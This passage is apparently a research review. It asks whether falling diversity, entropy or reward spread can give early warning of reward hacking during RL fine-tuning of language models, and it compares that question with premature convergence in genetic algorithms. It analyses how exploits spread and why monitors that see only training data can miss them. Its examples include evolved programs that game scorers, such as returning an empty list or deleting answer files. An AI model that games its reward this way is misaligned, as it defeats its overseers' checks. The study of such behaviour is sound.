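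However, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found generally weak correlations between the covariance and the change in entropy. It suggests the cause may be a mismatch between the simple optimiser in the theory and the one used in practice. Hao and colleagues also found rank correlations of only 0.04 to 0.08 for Cui and colleagues' estimate, against 0.61 to 0.72 for their own token-level version, which accounts for clipping and the entropy at each position.

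Some of the disagreement may come from differences in time scale, since changes between checkpoints are larger and less noisy than changes from one update to the next. The formula seems useful for explaining why entropy falls over a run, but a poor basis for an alarm that checks each update.

### An exploit that always scores

Take a single prompt on which an exploit always scores 1, while an honest attempt scores 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. If the exploit makes up a share p of the model's outputs, the mean reward is

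m = p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.8p

and the variance, the square of reward spread, is m(1 − m). The last two columns of the table give the effective number of strategies when the honest attempts divide equally among four or sixteen strategies and the exploit counts as one more.

| Exploit share p | Mean reward m | Reward variance | Zero-variance groups of eight | Effective strategies (4 honest) | Effective strategies (16 honest) |
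|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 17% | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 7% | 4.8 | 16.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 3% | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.8% | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 2% | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 17% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.9375 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 66% | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Reward variance rises until the exploit accounts for 37.5% of outputs, then falls, reaching zero when every output is a hack. It returns to its starting value only when three quarters of outputs are hacks. The share of zero-variance groups follows the opposite pattern, falling first and then rising. Deng and colleagues date the onset of hacking to the step at which half of outputs are hacks, so an alarm triggered by variance falling below its starting value would come too late.

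The selection equation also gives the timing, if honest attempts never get better:

Δp ≈ 0.8 η p(1 − p)

The exploit's share follows an S-shaped curve. With η = 0.1 and a starting share of one in a thousand, the exploit reaches 10% of outputs after about 59 rounds, 37.5% after 80, half after 86 and three quarters after 100. Real training steps differ in size, so only the proportions matter. For most of this rise, the exploit hardly affects the reward variance. At a share of one in a thousand, the difference in success rate between the exploit and honest attempts accounts for only 0.4% of the variance. The rest is luck among the honest attempts. The model cannot learn to repeat luck, so luck does not drive selection. Fisher's own statement of the theorem accordingly refers to genetic variance.

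The factor of 0.8 is the exploit's advantage over honest work, so harder problems should speed up its spread. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found a difference in this direction when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against AI judges with known flaws. Hacking began in 12 of 21 runs on problems the original model solved about 17% of the time, and in none of the runs on problems it solved about 76% of the time. GRPO gives each success a larger advantage when successes are rarer. In a group of eight, a lone success gets 2.65, whereas each of seven successes gets 0.38.

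### Honest learning gives the same reward spread

Now suppose the model gets better at the problem instead of cheating, and its success rate climbs from 0.2 to 0.95. The columns for mean reward, reward variance and zero-variance groups stay the same, because with binary rewards and independent rollouts all three depend only on the prompt's pass rate.

The average within-prompt variance across a batch contains slightly more information than the overall pass rate, because it also reflects how unevenly the passes fall across prompts. If two prompts each have a pass rate of 0.5, the average variance is 0.25. If one has a pass rate of 0 and the other 1, the average variance is zero, though the overall pass rate is still 50%. The average still depends only on the pass rates of the individual prompts. This limit doesn't apply to graded scores, such as those from a reward model, because scores with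 the same mean can have different spreads.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a broader limit on monitors that use only the prompts, responses, rewards and gradients from training. They compare two cases with the same scorer, starting model and training algorithm, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some are hacks. Training never uses correctness, so these data have the same distribution in both cases, and the monitor is equally likely to raise an alarm in either.

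The theorem allows for any division of accepted answers into correct ones and hacks. A diversity monitor relies on real exploits having recognisable patterns, such as the same trick reused across unrelated problems. They may have such patterns, but finding out requires checking at least some answers by other means.

### Strategy counts

Strategy counts contain information that the pass rate lacks. In the example, with n equally common honest strategies, the entropy over strategies is

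H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log n

The first two terms measure uncertainty about whether an output is an exploit, and the last measures the variety of honest attempts. H is highest when the exploit is as common as each honest strategy, at p = 1/(n + 1).

With four honest strategies, H peaks at p = 0.2 and returns to its starting value only at p = 0.5. This is also the point of onset by Deng and colleagues' criterion, so the lead time is zero. With sixteen strategies, H peaks at about p = 0.06 and returns to its starting value at about p = 0.16, some 21 rounds before onset. A practical alarm would need a clear fall in diversity. If it fired when the effective number of strategies was 20% below its starting value, it would fire about 10 rounds before onset with sixteen strategies and 7 rounds after onset with four. Diversity loss therefore gives better warning when the model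 begins with many ways of attempting the task.

Counting only rewarded outputs gives an earlier signal because it excludes the many honest failures. The exploit's share of rewarded outputs is p/m, which Moya and colleagues call the hacked share. It is 36% when the exploit makes up 10% of all outputs. With four honest strategies, the entropy over rewarded outputs falls back to its starting value when the exploit makes up a sixth of all outputs, about 20 rounds before onset. However, a model that settles on one honest strategy can produce the same fall in entropy.

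### What the example assumes

In the example, successful honest programs and the exploit both score 1, and the selection equation preserves the ratio between equally rewarded outputs, as *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes. If the model could raise the probability of each successful program separately, an exploit that started as one in a thousand outputs would end up as only about 0.5% of them. The exploit takes over in the example because the model cannot predict which honest attempts will succeed. Rewarding a successful one therefore reinforces honest attempts in general, and four fifths of those fail.

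Moya and colleagues derive a general condition for exact gradient steps with binary rewards. The hacked share q grows if and only if

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

H stands for hacks, G for correct answers and N for rejected ones, and each s is the direction in parameter space that makes that type of answer more likely. The second term is never negative, and with the directions fixed it grows with q, so hacking can reinforce itself. The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also shifts the model from correct answers towards hacks, and it can be negative enough to stop hacking from growing. It is zero in the example because successful and failed honest attempts come from the same approach. An exploit should therefore do best where the model has trouble learning what separates success from failure.

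The example also treats the exploit as a single strategy. If the model cheats in many distinct ways, such as hard-coding different answers for each problem, strategy counts may stay high throughout. And the example assumes that an output's reward does not depend on how common that output is. Fitness sharing would change this by dividing a solution's score by the number of similar solutions.

The order can reverse if the model loses diversity for other reasons before it finds the exploit, which may be common. Across 11 models, Cui and colleagues found that 73% of the entropy loss occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps, as accuracy rose, on mathematics and coding tasks chosen to avoid reward hacking. If an exploit first appeared at step 500 of such a run, low entropy would precede it by hundreds of steps, but a warning based on low entropy would also be triggered in runs that never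 hacked.

This early narrowing also changes how the exploit affects diversity. If only one honest strategy is left, the effective number of strategies rises from 1 as the exploit spreads and peaks at 2 when half of the outputs are hacks. A monitor would then need to look for an unexpected rise in diversity.

### How low diversity can keep an exploit hidden

Training can reinforce an exploit only after the model has produced it. Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 answers from their original model, and only 19 contained any of the 14 kinds of exploit they were studying. They therefore planted exploits at different rates in an earlier round of fine-tuning. To predict which exploit each run would adopt first, they multiplied the rate at which the model produced each exploit by the rate at which the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs in which hacking set in, the exploit with the highest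 product took hold first. The exploit with the highest acceptance rate did so in only six.

Early narrowing can make a rare exploit even less likely to appear. Each of these runs sampled 76,800 answers. An exploit with a constant probability of one in 100,000 per answer would appear at least once in 54% of such runs. If training on honest solutions cut that probability to one in a million before the exploit first appeared, the figure would drop to 7%. A narrow model may therefore be less likely to start hacking, although narrowing could equally favour an exploit that resembles the model's preferred solutions.

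One exploit can also hide another. Lyu and colleagues planted two exploits in each of several further runs. In four of them, the more common exploit took hold first, although the judge accepted the other more readily. In three of those four, the other exploit took hold later and had replaced the first by step 300. In the fourth, the model stopped producing the other exploit before it would have had an advantage, and the first remained.

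## Premature convergence in genetic algorithms and its warning signs

Researchers on genetic algorithms have treated shrinking diversity as a sign of trouble since the 1970s, and some built methods that respond to it automatically. These methods often helped, but they addressed premature convergence, in which a population gets stuck at a local optimum (a solution that no small change improves, although better ones exist elsewhere). Reward hacking is a different problem, which limits what RL fine-tuning can borrow from this work.

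### How a population loses variety

A genetic algorithm usually encodes each candidate solution as a string of bits. Each position in the string is a gene, and its possible values, 0 and 1, are alleles. The first population is random. Under standard selection, a solution's expected number of offspring in each generation is its fitness divided by the average fitness. Crossover then swaps parts of the strings between most pairs of parents, and mutation flips each bit of the offspring with a small probability.

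*Adaptive Probabilities of Crossover and Mutation in Genetic Algorithms* (Srinivas and Patnaik, 1994) gives typical ranges of 0.5 to 1 for the crossover probability and 0.005 to 0.05 for the mutation probability. Crossover only rearranges alleles that the population still has. If every solution has a 0 in some position, crossover can't produce half of all possible strings until a mutation restores the 1. A high mutation rate would restore it sooner but would also turn the algorithm into a random search.

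Selection pressure is one cause of the loss of diversity. A solution with ten times the mean fitness has ten offspring on average, and because the population size is fixed, these displace other solutions' offspring. Useful alleles can disappear this way if they occur only in solutions with poor overall fitness.

The other cause is random drift, which removes alleles even when fitness plays no part. Suppose a population has four solutions, two with a 1 and two with a 0 at a gene that does not affect fitness. Each member of the next generation copies a randomly chosen parent, so the outcome is like four coin flips. There is a 12.5% chance that all four come out the same, which eliminates one allele. If they split three to one, the more common allele is more likely to be copied in the next generation. About half of such populations lose an allele within three generations, and 93% do within ten.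 Larger populations drift more slowly. If variety is measured as the chance that two random draws differ, a population of N loses on average a fraction 1/N of its remaining variety per generation. A population of 50 therefore loses about 64% of its variety in 50 generations through drift alone.

Kenneth De Jong's 1975 doctoral thesis provided a way to measure this damage. An allele is lost when no solution has it any more, and De Jong called a gene converged once at least 95% of the population shared one value for it. De Jong's "expected value" selection also reduces drift. In a common version, each solution's number of offspring is its expected number rounded up or down. If all solutions are equally fit, each gets exactly one offspring, so selection causes no drift.

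*Maintaining Diversity in Genetic Search* (Mauldin, 1984) used a stricter method, a uniqueness rule that required each new solution to differ from every existing one by a minimum number of bits. This minimum shrank as the run went on. The rule improved the best solutions found and slowed or prevented premature convergence, but it lowered the average fitness of all solutions generated during the run.

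Banning exact duplicates achieves much less. Sudholt and Squillero (2025), in *Theory and Practice of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Computation*, illustrate this with TwoMax, a test problem on strings of n bits. A string's fitness is its number of ones or its number of zeros, whichever is larger, and the task is to get both the all-ones and the all-zeros string into one population. In a simple algorithm with mutation only and a fairly small population, one side soon takes over, and the expected time to find both strings grows at least in proportion to nⁿ. Banning duplicates lowers this bound only to nⁿ⁻¹, because a string with a single 1 among zeros counts as different from the all-zeros string. The members of a population can therefore all be nearly the same without being duplicates, like the eight loops in group C that differ only in their variable names.

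Allowing only one solution per fitness value also fails on TwoMax. The all-ones and all-zeros strings have the same fitness, so this rule treats the two most different solutions as duplicates.

### The share of solutions that leave offspring

Counts of lost alleles reveal a takeover only after it has done its damage. James Baker's paper in Grefenstette's *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications* (1985) proposes two earlier signs. One is the largest expected number of offspring of any solution. The other is percent involvement:

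percent involvement = 100 × (solutions with at least one offspring) / (population size)

In Baker's experiments, its normal range was about 94 to 100%.

An invented example shows how these signs behave. A population of 50 has one solution with fitness 20 and 49 with fitness 1. The 49 ordinary solutions start out evenly divided between alleles at every gene. For simplicity, selection copies solutions without crossover or mutation. Bias, another of Baker's measures, is the percentage of the population that has the more common allele, averaged over genes.

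| Generation | Copies of the best | Largest expected offspring | Percent involvement | Best minus average fitness | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 14.5 | 73% | 18.6 | 51% |
| 1 | 14 | 3.2 | 39% | 13.7 | 64% |
| 2 | 44 | 1.1 | 89% | 2.3 | 94% |
| 3 | 50 | 1.0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Percent involvement is already abnormal in generation 0, when the genes are still almost evenly divided. It is lowest one generation later, when the copies of the best solution reproduce. It then returns to normal because the population is uniform and its members are again equally fit. A normal value can therefore mean either that no takeover has begun or that one has finished, so users of this measure have to watch for the dip.

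Baker saw the same order of events on a function designed to provoke a takeover. The function was a gentle slope with a tall spike in less than 0.5% of the search space. In the plotted run, the largest expected number of offspring jumped in generation 3, and percent involvement reached its minimum in generation 4. Bias made its main jump in generation 4, followed by the number of converged alleles in generation 5 and lost alleles in generation 6. The first two measures therefore gave at most three generations of warning. Percent involvement dropped again around generation 23, but this drop was uninformative because the population was already over 90% converged.

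Baker's methods responded to these signs in two ways. Hybrid methods switched temporarily to ranking, in which a solution's expected number of offspring depends on its fitness rank rather than its fitness value. The best solution then had an expected 1.1 offspring and the worst about 0.9, so no solution could take over quickly. The other response was to enlarge the population until enough of the old solutions had offspring.

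On a standard test function with 25 peaks, the hybrid that monitored percent involvement preserved diversity much better than the one that monitored the largest expected number of offspring. But ranking throughout the run, with no alarm, gave the best final results. After 2,000 evaluations it had lost no alleles, whereas standard selection had lost nearly half. However, ranking was slow, and its results became competitive only after about 900 evaluations. The alarm was a compromise between the speed of standard selection and the safety of ranking. Baker averaged only five runs per method and called for tests on more functions.

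### The gap between best and average fitness

Srinivas and Patnaik used a simpler sign of convergence, the gap between the best fitness in the population, f_max, and the average, f̄. As the population gathers around one solution, the gap shrinks. A rule that raised mutation for everyone at that point would also damage good solutions, so they made the rate depend on each solution's own fitness f:

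mutation probability = 0.5 × (f_max − f) / (f_max − f̄), if f is at least average

Each bit of a solution with below-average fitness mutates with probability 0.5, which makes the solution completely random. The crossover probability follows a similar formula, but without the factor of 0.5 and using the fitness of the better parent. These formulas leave the best solution unchanged, which could let it take over the population, so every solution has a basic mutation rate of 0.005.

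Suppose the best fitness is 1 and the average is 0.6. A solution with fitness 0.9 has a mutation probability of 0.125. If the average rises to 0.85, the same solution's probability rises to 0.33. Mutation becomes more likely as the population converges, but the best solutions are always the least likely to mutate.

The adaptive algorithm worked well in most tests. Each algorithm ran 30 times per problem. When the task was to find weights for a small neural network that reproduces its input, the standard algorithm got stuck at a local optimum in 26 runs and the adaptive one in none. On a function with many closely spaced peaks, the counts were 23 and 6.

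The exception was a "deceptive" function made of three-bit blocks. The best block, 111, scores 30, but any block one bit away from it scores 0, and 000 scores 28. Small improvements therefore lead away from the best answer. On this function, the standard algorithm got stuck 8 times and the adaptive one 9 times. On a function with a single peak, neither got stuck, but the standard algorithm was slightly faster.

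The gap also shrinks when a population reaches the best possible solution, so a shrinking gap can indicate either success or premature convergence. In Srinivas and Patnaik's example of premature convergence, the population settled at a fitness of 0.5, which they could recognize as a failure only because they knew the maximum was 1. A false alarm did little harm in their method because the response left the best solutions intact. A diversity alarm that stopped a training run would need to be more reliable.

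### Switching between exploring and exploiting

Rasmus Ursem's method, first published in 2002, uses diversity to control the whole search. Ursem (2003), in *Models for Evolutionary Algorithms and Their Applications in System Identification*, measures it as the average distance of solutions from the centre of the population:

diversity = (1 / (L × N)) × Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖

Here xᵢ is a solution written as a list of coordinates, x̄ is the population's average, N is the population's size and L is the length of the search space's diagonal. Dividing by L makes the measure comparable across problems.

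The algorithm has two diversity thresholds. While diversity is high, it uses selection and recombination, which bring the population together. When diversity falls below the lower threshold, it switches to mutations that push solutions away from the centre. It continues mutating, regardless of the effect on fitness, until diversity exceeds the upper threshold, then returns to selection and recombination. The gap between the thresholds prevents constant switching.

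Distance from the centre measures how spread out a population is, not how many different solutions it contains. If half the population is at one end of a line and half at the other, the measure reaches its maximum of 0.5, even though there are only two distinct solutions.

Ursem also recorded how diverse the population was whenever fitness improved, and found that most improvements came at very low diversity. Some convergence was therefore productive, and an alarm set at a moderate level of diversity would have interrupted the search just before its most useful phase. Ursem concluded that a search seems to need periods of both high and low diversity, and noted that researchers rarely analyse what level is appropriate.

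Eshelman's *The CHC Adaptive Search Algorithm* describes an algorithm, CHC, that goes further by restarting the search when it detects convergence. CHC allows two parents to reproduce only if their strings differ by more than a threshold, which starts at a quarter of the string's length and falls when no suitable pairs remain. Once the threshold reaches zero and the search has stalled for several generations, CHC keeps the best solution and refills the population with copies of it, flipping about 35% of the bits in each. Ursem reports that CHC beat a traditional genetic algorithm on nearly all of Eshelman's test problems.

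### Whether diversity goes with success

If diversity loss were a reliable sign of failure, successful runs should stay more diverse than unsuccessful ones. *Diversity in Genetic Programming* (Burke, Gustafson and Kendall, 2004) tests this in genetic programming, which evolves computer programs. Gustafson's doctoral thesis, *An Analysis of Diversity in Genetic Programming* (2004), describes the experiments in detail.

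The experiments used four problems: guiding an artificial ant along a trail of food, checking whether a five-bit input has even parity, and fitting two mathematical functions. Each of the 50 independent runs per problem evolved a population of 500 programs for about 50 generations, using crossover but no mutation. Diversity measures included the number of distinct programs, the number of distinct fitness values, the entropy of the fitness values, and two edit distances that compare each program with the best one found so far.

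For each measure, Gustafson ranked the 50 runs by diversity and by best fitness, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n³ − n)

where d is the difference between a run's two ranks and n is the number of runs. Lower fitness values were better in these problems, so a negative correlation would mean that more diverse runs did better.

Burke and colleagues found that the correlation between diversity and fitness varied. An earlier study by Burke, Gustafson and colleagues, *Advanced Population Diversity Measures in Genetic Programming* (2002), found that successful runs on three benchmark problems tended to have programs with similar structures but a wide range of fitness values. Because structural diversity can be low while fitness diversity is high, a report of falling diversity is useful as a warning only if it specifies the measure.

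In Gustafson's function-fitting runs, the number of distinct fitness values fell at first and then rose sharply. In the parity runs it rose until the last generation, while the programs' structures generally became more like that of the best program. An alarm triggered by the early fall in the function-fitting runs would have come just before a recovery. These correlations also compare whole runs with one another, so even a strong one would not show that a fall within a run predicts its outcome.

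### When the highest fitness belongs to an exploit

All these methods rely on higher fitness being better. Premature convergence stops an algorithm from optimising its stated objective. In reward hacking, the algorithm optimises the objective successfully, but the objective is flawed. Genetic algorithms also hack rewards. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects dozens of anecdotes from researchers whose algorithms found unexpected solutions, many of them exploits.

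GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs and scores them by the tests they pass, was once given a sorting program to repair. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. Premature convergence on a half-working sorting routine would have kept the population from finding this exploit.

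In another experiment, a program's fitness depended on how closely its output matched correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every program a perfect score. The spread of fitness would have dropped to zero without warning as soon as the exploit worked, while the programs would have been as varied as before. Selection could not then have favoured the program responsible because, as Gustafson notes, selection becomes random when all fitness values are equal.

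A more diverse search may therefore find a flaw sooner. Suppose the highest peak in Srinivas and Patnaik's function with many peaks had been an exploit and all the lower peaks honest solutions. The adaptive algorithm would then have done worse than the standard one, reaching the exploit in 24 of 30 runs instead of 7. This is only a thought experiment, since real exploits can also be easy to find or score no higher than honest work. But it fits with Deng and colleagues' finding that hacking took over sooner when each prompt had more rollouts.

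### What carries over to RL fine-tuning

Selection removes variety in both genetic algorithms and RL fine-tuning, whether the reward is sound or flawed. Genetic algorithms commonly use fitness scaling to keep selection pressure steady as fitness values change. GRPO does something similar when it divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes a given difference in reward count for more when rewards are close together.

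Lost variety is also hard to recover in both genetic algorithms and RL fine-tuning. In TwoMax with 20 bits, a population stuck at the all-zeros string needs all 20 bits to flip in one mutation, which has a probability of about one in 10²⁶. A language model rarely gives an output a probability of exactly zero, but training cannot reinforce an output that it never samples. Mutation restores a lost allele at a constant rate, but GRPO has no such operator, and an output's probability can keep falling as training continues.

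A genetic algorithm that samples parents at random keeps losing alleles to drift even when all solutions are equally fit. In GRPO, by contrast, a group whose rewards are all equal provides no reward signal. Random sampling can still reduce variety in groups with differing rewards, as in Gai and colleagues' analysis.

GRPO's lack of separate lineages makes targeted repairs harder. A genetic algorithm can keep an unusual solution unchanged indefinitely, and Ursem's mutations can move one solution without altering another. In a language model, however, an update intended to restore one strategy can affect others through the shared weights. The difference is smaller in practice because lineages often die out. Gustafson cites work on genetic programming in which final populations often descended from a single member of the first generation.

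Crossover may be a more important difference. Diversity helps a genetic algorithm partly because crossover can combine good parts of two different parents in one offspring. GRPO never combines two rollouts, so evidence that diversity helped a search with crossover may overstate how much it would help GRPO.

The drop in average quality that comes with preserving diversity is also harder to accept in RL fine-tuning. People who use a genetic algorithm typically keep only the best solution, so the lower average fitness under Mauldin's rule matters little, but a language model gives its users a sample from its distribution, so they are worse off when average quality is poor.

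Some of these diagnostics carry over better than others. With pass-or-fail rewards, the closest counterpart to percent involvement is the share of rollouts that an update makes more likely. In a group with mixed results, that share is the pass rate. On a problem with a 20% pass rate, it would be far below Baker's normal range from the first step, and it would rise as an exploit spread. If any rollout passes, the gap between best and average reward is one minus the pass rate, so it shrinks the same way under honest learning and hacking. Both signs might be more useful with a reward model's graded scores, because a new exploit could then score far above everything else, like the dominant solution in the example. A genuine breakthrough could do the same. Ursem's measure is computed from the solutions rather than their fitness, and its closest counterpart is the average distance between embeddings.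 It is the only one of these signs that could distinguish group B, which has four strategies, from group C, which has one.

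## Entropy and reward-spread collapse in language models

Most published records of diversity during RL fine-tuning come from language-model runs that nobody suspects of hacking. A diversity-based alarm should not go off in these runs, but policy entropy falls steeply in many that go well and rises in several that fail. When training rewards a model for agreeing with itself, however, the loss of diversity can itself be the reward hack.

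### A fitted law for entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues found that a simple curve connects policy entropy H with accuracy R on held-out problems:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and its training data. As entropy falls toward zero, accuracy rises toward a ceiling of b − a. The slope of the curve is −a·exp(H), so the same loss of entropy goes with a larger gain in accuracy early in training than late. At an entropy of 0.5, the gain in accuracy per unit of entropy lost is 1.65 times what it is near zero.

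The evidence covers 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics and coding without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. Two constants were enough to fit curves with more than 200 data points. GRPO and two other algorithms produced the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B. For the Qwen2.5 family, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200. The average error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding.

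R measures correct answers on separate problems, so it is closer to the true reward than to the proxy reward. Entropy fell in every run while accuracy rose, so a low-entropy alarm would have gone off in all of them.

The close fit is weaker evidence of causation than it may seem, because any two quantities that change quickly at first and level off at about the same time will trace a smooth curve when plotted against each other. Cui and colleagues interpret the curve as a trade of entropy for accuracy, but they do not claim the law is universal, and they note that other researchers saw different patterns with different models or training data.

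*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* tests whether a model must lose entropy to improve. It trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with an entropy bonus that switches on only when entropy falls below its starting level. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems kept rising and ended higher than with ordinary GRPO. This result does not contradict the fitted law, which applies only to runs without such a bonus, but it does show that a model can improve without a lasting loss of entropy.

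*Revisiting Entropy* measured the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy, which would be close to −1 if accuracy always rose as entropy fell. The correlation was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, between −0.15 and 0.42 on five mathematics benchmarks, and 0.63 on a test of instruction following. Entropy was therefore a poor guide to accuracy in mathematics, the only subject in the training data.

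The same study found that GRPO made the model more confident in both its right and wrong answers, and narrowed the gap in confidence between them. A bonus for low entropy made this worse. Low entropy therefore shows that a model has become confident, but not whether its confidence is justified.

### Settings that speed up or reverse entropy loss

How fast entropy falls depends on ordinary training settings, which *Revisiting Entropy* varied one at a time. The first was the clipping limits on the probability ratio, usually 0.8 and 1.2. Raising the upper limit to 1.28 prevented collapse and increased entropy during training. Lowering the lower limit to 0.72 caused the most severe collapse, because it let training make unlikely tokens even rarer. Removing both limits left entropy higher than the usual limits did.

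The second setting was the number of updates per batch of rollouts. After the first update, the remaining rollouts come from a slightly outdated model, so further updates on them are called off-policy. With four updates instead of one, entropy fell faster under the usual clipping limits and rose faster under the higher upper limit. More updates also raised the training reward, but average accuracy on held-out mathematics problems improved by less than one percentage point, and pass@64 fell.

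Entropy also fell further when the training dataset was smaller and, in most comparisons, when its problems were more similar. But a model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on 17,000, so its extra loss of entropy did little visible harm.

Raising one clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 can therefore reverse the direction in which entropy moves, even with the same model, data and reward. Anyone who sets an entropy threshold for one configuration would have to set it again after changing the clipping limits, the number of updates or the dataset.

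### Reward spread before a collapse

*RAGEN* provides the best-known evidence that reward spread can fall before training fails. It used either GRPO or PPO to train a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on three simple tasks. In Bandit, the agent chooses between two options with uncertain payoffs. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes to target squares, and in FrozenLake, it crosses a grid where its moves have partly random effects. Each batch contained 8 starting prompts with 16 rollouts each.

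Performance on Bandit and Sokoban improved at first and then collapsed. Early in training, the Bandit agent reasoned in varied ways about what its options might mean. Later it repeated fixed phrases, a pattern that the researchers call the "Echo Trap". They reported these approximate timings for the PPO runs:

| Task | Reward spread | Average reward | Gradient spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Drops sharply at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Step 90 |
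| Bandit | Reaches its lowest point at step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Step 170 |
| Sokoban | Collapses near step 10 | Collapses near step 10 | Step 110 |

A gradient spike is a sudden jump in the size of the computed training update. Recovery became unlikely once these spikes began. Reward spread gave about 50 steps of warning in two runs and none in the third.

However, the landmarks differ from run to run. One is a sharp drop and another is a lowest point. The researchers identified them from the finished curves, rather than choosing a threshold in advance and counting how often it would have been right.

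The FrozenLake warning could also mean only that the agent had become good at the task. The reward spread dropped when performance was nearly optimal, and it shrinks when nearly every rollout succeeds. *RAGEN* describes reward spread as an early indicator of convergence. In Bandit, stopping the run when the spread reached its minimum would have missed the best agent.

The researchers then tested whether prompts with a low reward spread contribute to the collapse. At each step, they ranked prompts by the standard deviation of reward across repeated rollouts and trained only on those with the highest values. With PPO on FrozenLake, keeping the top 75% extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping the top 50% avoided the collapse. The benefit was smaller with GRPO. Their final method keeps only the top 25%, although they warn that this may be too strict for some tasks. The method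 also drops the KL penalty and changes the clipping limits, so its results don't show how much filtering helps on its own.

These experiments show that choosing prompts by reward spread can stabilise training, but not that a fall in spread reliably predicts a collapse. Filtering could also backfire when the reward has a flaw, because it would favour prompts on which the model exploits the flaw in some rollouts but not all.

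More importantly for the diversity hypothesis, the failures in *RAGEN* are collapses of task reward, not reward hacking. The closest thing to hacking in these experiments was a decline in reasoning. By step 200, the agent's average reasoning length had shrunk from 66 to 18 tokens in Bandit and from 307 to 90 in Sokoban. Some agents received high rewards despite incoherent or invented reasoning. But the reward depended on task success and response format, not reasoning quality, and these agents did succeed at the task.

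### Runs that fail with rising entropy

In *RAGEN*, entropy declined steadily in the more stable GRPO run on FrozenLake but rose quickly or changed erratically in the GRPO runs that failed on Bandit and Sokoban. Later work found similar rises in single-turn tasks.

In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied collapses in two 4-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Gemma3. They dated a collapse to step t if the reward fell below half its value at t within the next 50 gradient steps and stayed there for at least ten steps. Qwen3 collapsed around step 160 on questions about tables and text and around step 200 on mathematics. Gemma3 collapsed around steps 360 and 600 on two mathematics datasets. In all four runs, entropy rose sharply as the collapse began.

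Because the criterion depends on what happens after step t, step t comes before most of the damage. A rise in entropy then could still give up to 50 steps of warning before the reward halves.

YSS and colleagues also intervened on entropy directly. They used each token's gradient to estimate how much the update would raise or lower entropy. Blocking updates that would sharply raise entropy kept training stable in all four settings. When they also blocked updates that would sharply lower it, all four runs collapsed earlier than they did with no filter. On one dataset, for example, Gemma3 collapsed at about step 250 instead of step 500. Stable training in these runs evidently involved some loss of entropy.

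The researchers deliberately chose configurations that collapse, so their results do not show how often entropy rises in healthy runs. All runs used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that normally has a higher upper clipping limit, and made four updates per batch. *Revisiting Entropy* found that entropy rises fastest under this combination, so the rise may be less common under standard GRPO settings.

In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) use "entropy explosion" for a milder problem. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics using DAPO. DAPO's higher clipping limit prevented entropy collapse, but entropy spiked between steps 10 and 80. After step 100 it remained high and unstable while accuracy levelled off. Most of the increase came from rollouts with negative advantages, which fits Hao and colleagues' point that penalising a likely token raises entropy.

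Accuracy improved sharply during most of the spike, so an alarm for rising entropy would have gone off during the most productive part of the run. Lowering the upper clipping limit did not fix the later plateau. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 40.6% with a limit of 1.26 and 32.3% with the usual 1.2.

Wu and colleagues also examined which tokens the model was most uncertain about. At step 20, these included words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often introduce second thoughts. By step 80, more formulaic words such as "so" and "let" dominated. The model's uncertainty had become concentrated in a narrower set of situations, but its average entropy was high, so someone looking only at that average would have concluded that the model was still exploring widely.

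### Random, wrong and scarce labels

Random rewards are a useful test because they contain no information about which outputs are good, and no output can exploit them. Some models improve anyway. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes worked as well as correct ones. Chen and colleagues found that entropy can also change under random rewards, mainly because of clipping. A change in entropy therefore does not prove that the model has learned either the intended task or an exploit from its reward.

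If a coin flip decides whether each rollout in a group of eight gets a reward of 1 or 0, the reward spread does not depend on the model's outputs. The spread will typically be about 0.47, and fewer than 1% of groups will have zero variance, even if all eight outputs are identical.

Rahman and colleagues also tested incorrect rewards by replacing the correct answer with the model's most common wrong answer for some share of the training problems. Replacing up to 30% did little harm in most settings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on mathematics benchmarks when at least half of the answers were wrong, but its training reward followed nearly the same path whether none or 90% were wrong. Reward spread would probably have been little help in detecting the decline either.

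They also measured semantic diversity, using a language model to group answers with similar reasoning. After training on eight mathematics problems, Llama's answers were more diverse than those of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but Llama learned less. Llama came within 1% of its maximum training reward by step 55, when it had gained 10.8 percentage points on MATH-500. Qwen took 302 steps to come within 1% of its own maximum, and had gained 29.7 points by then.

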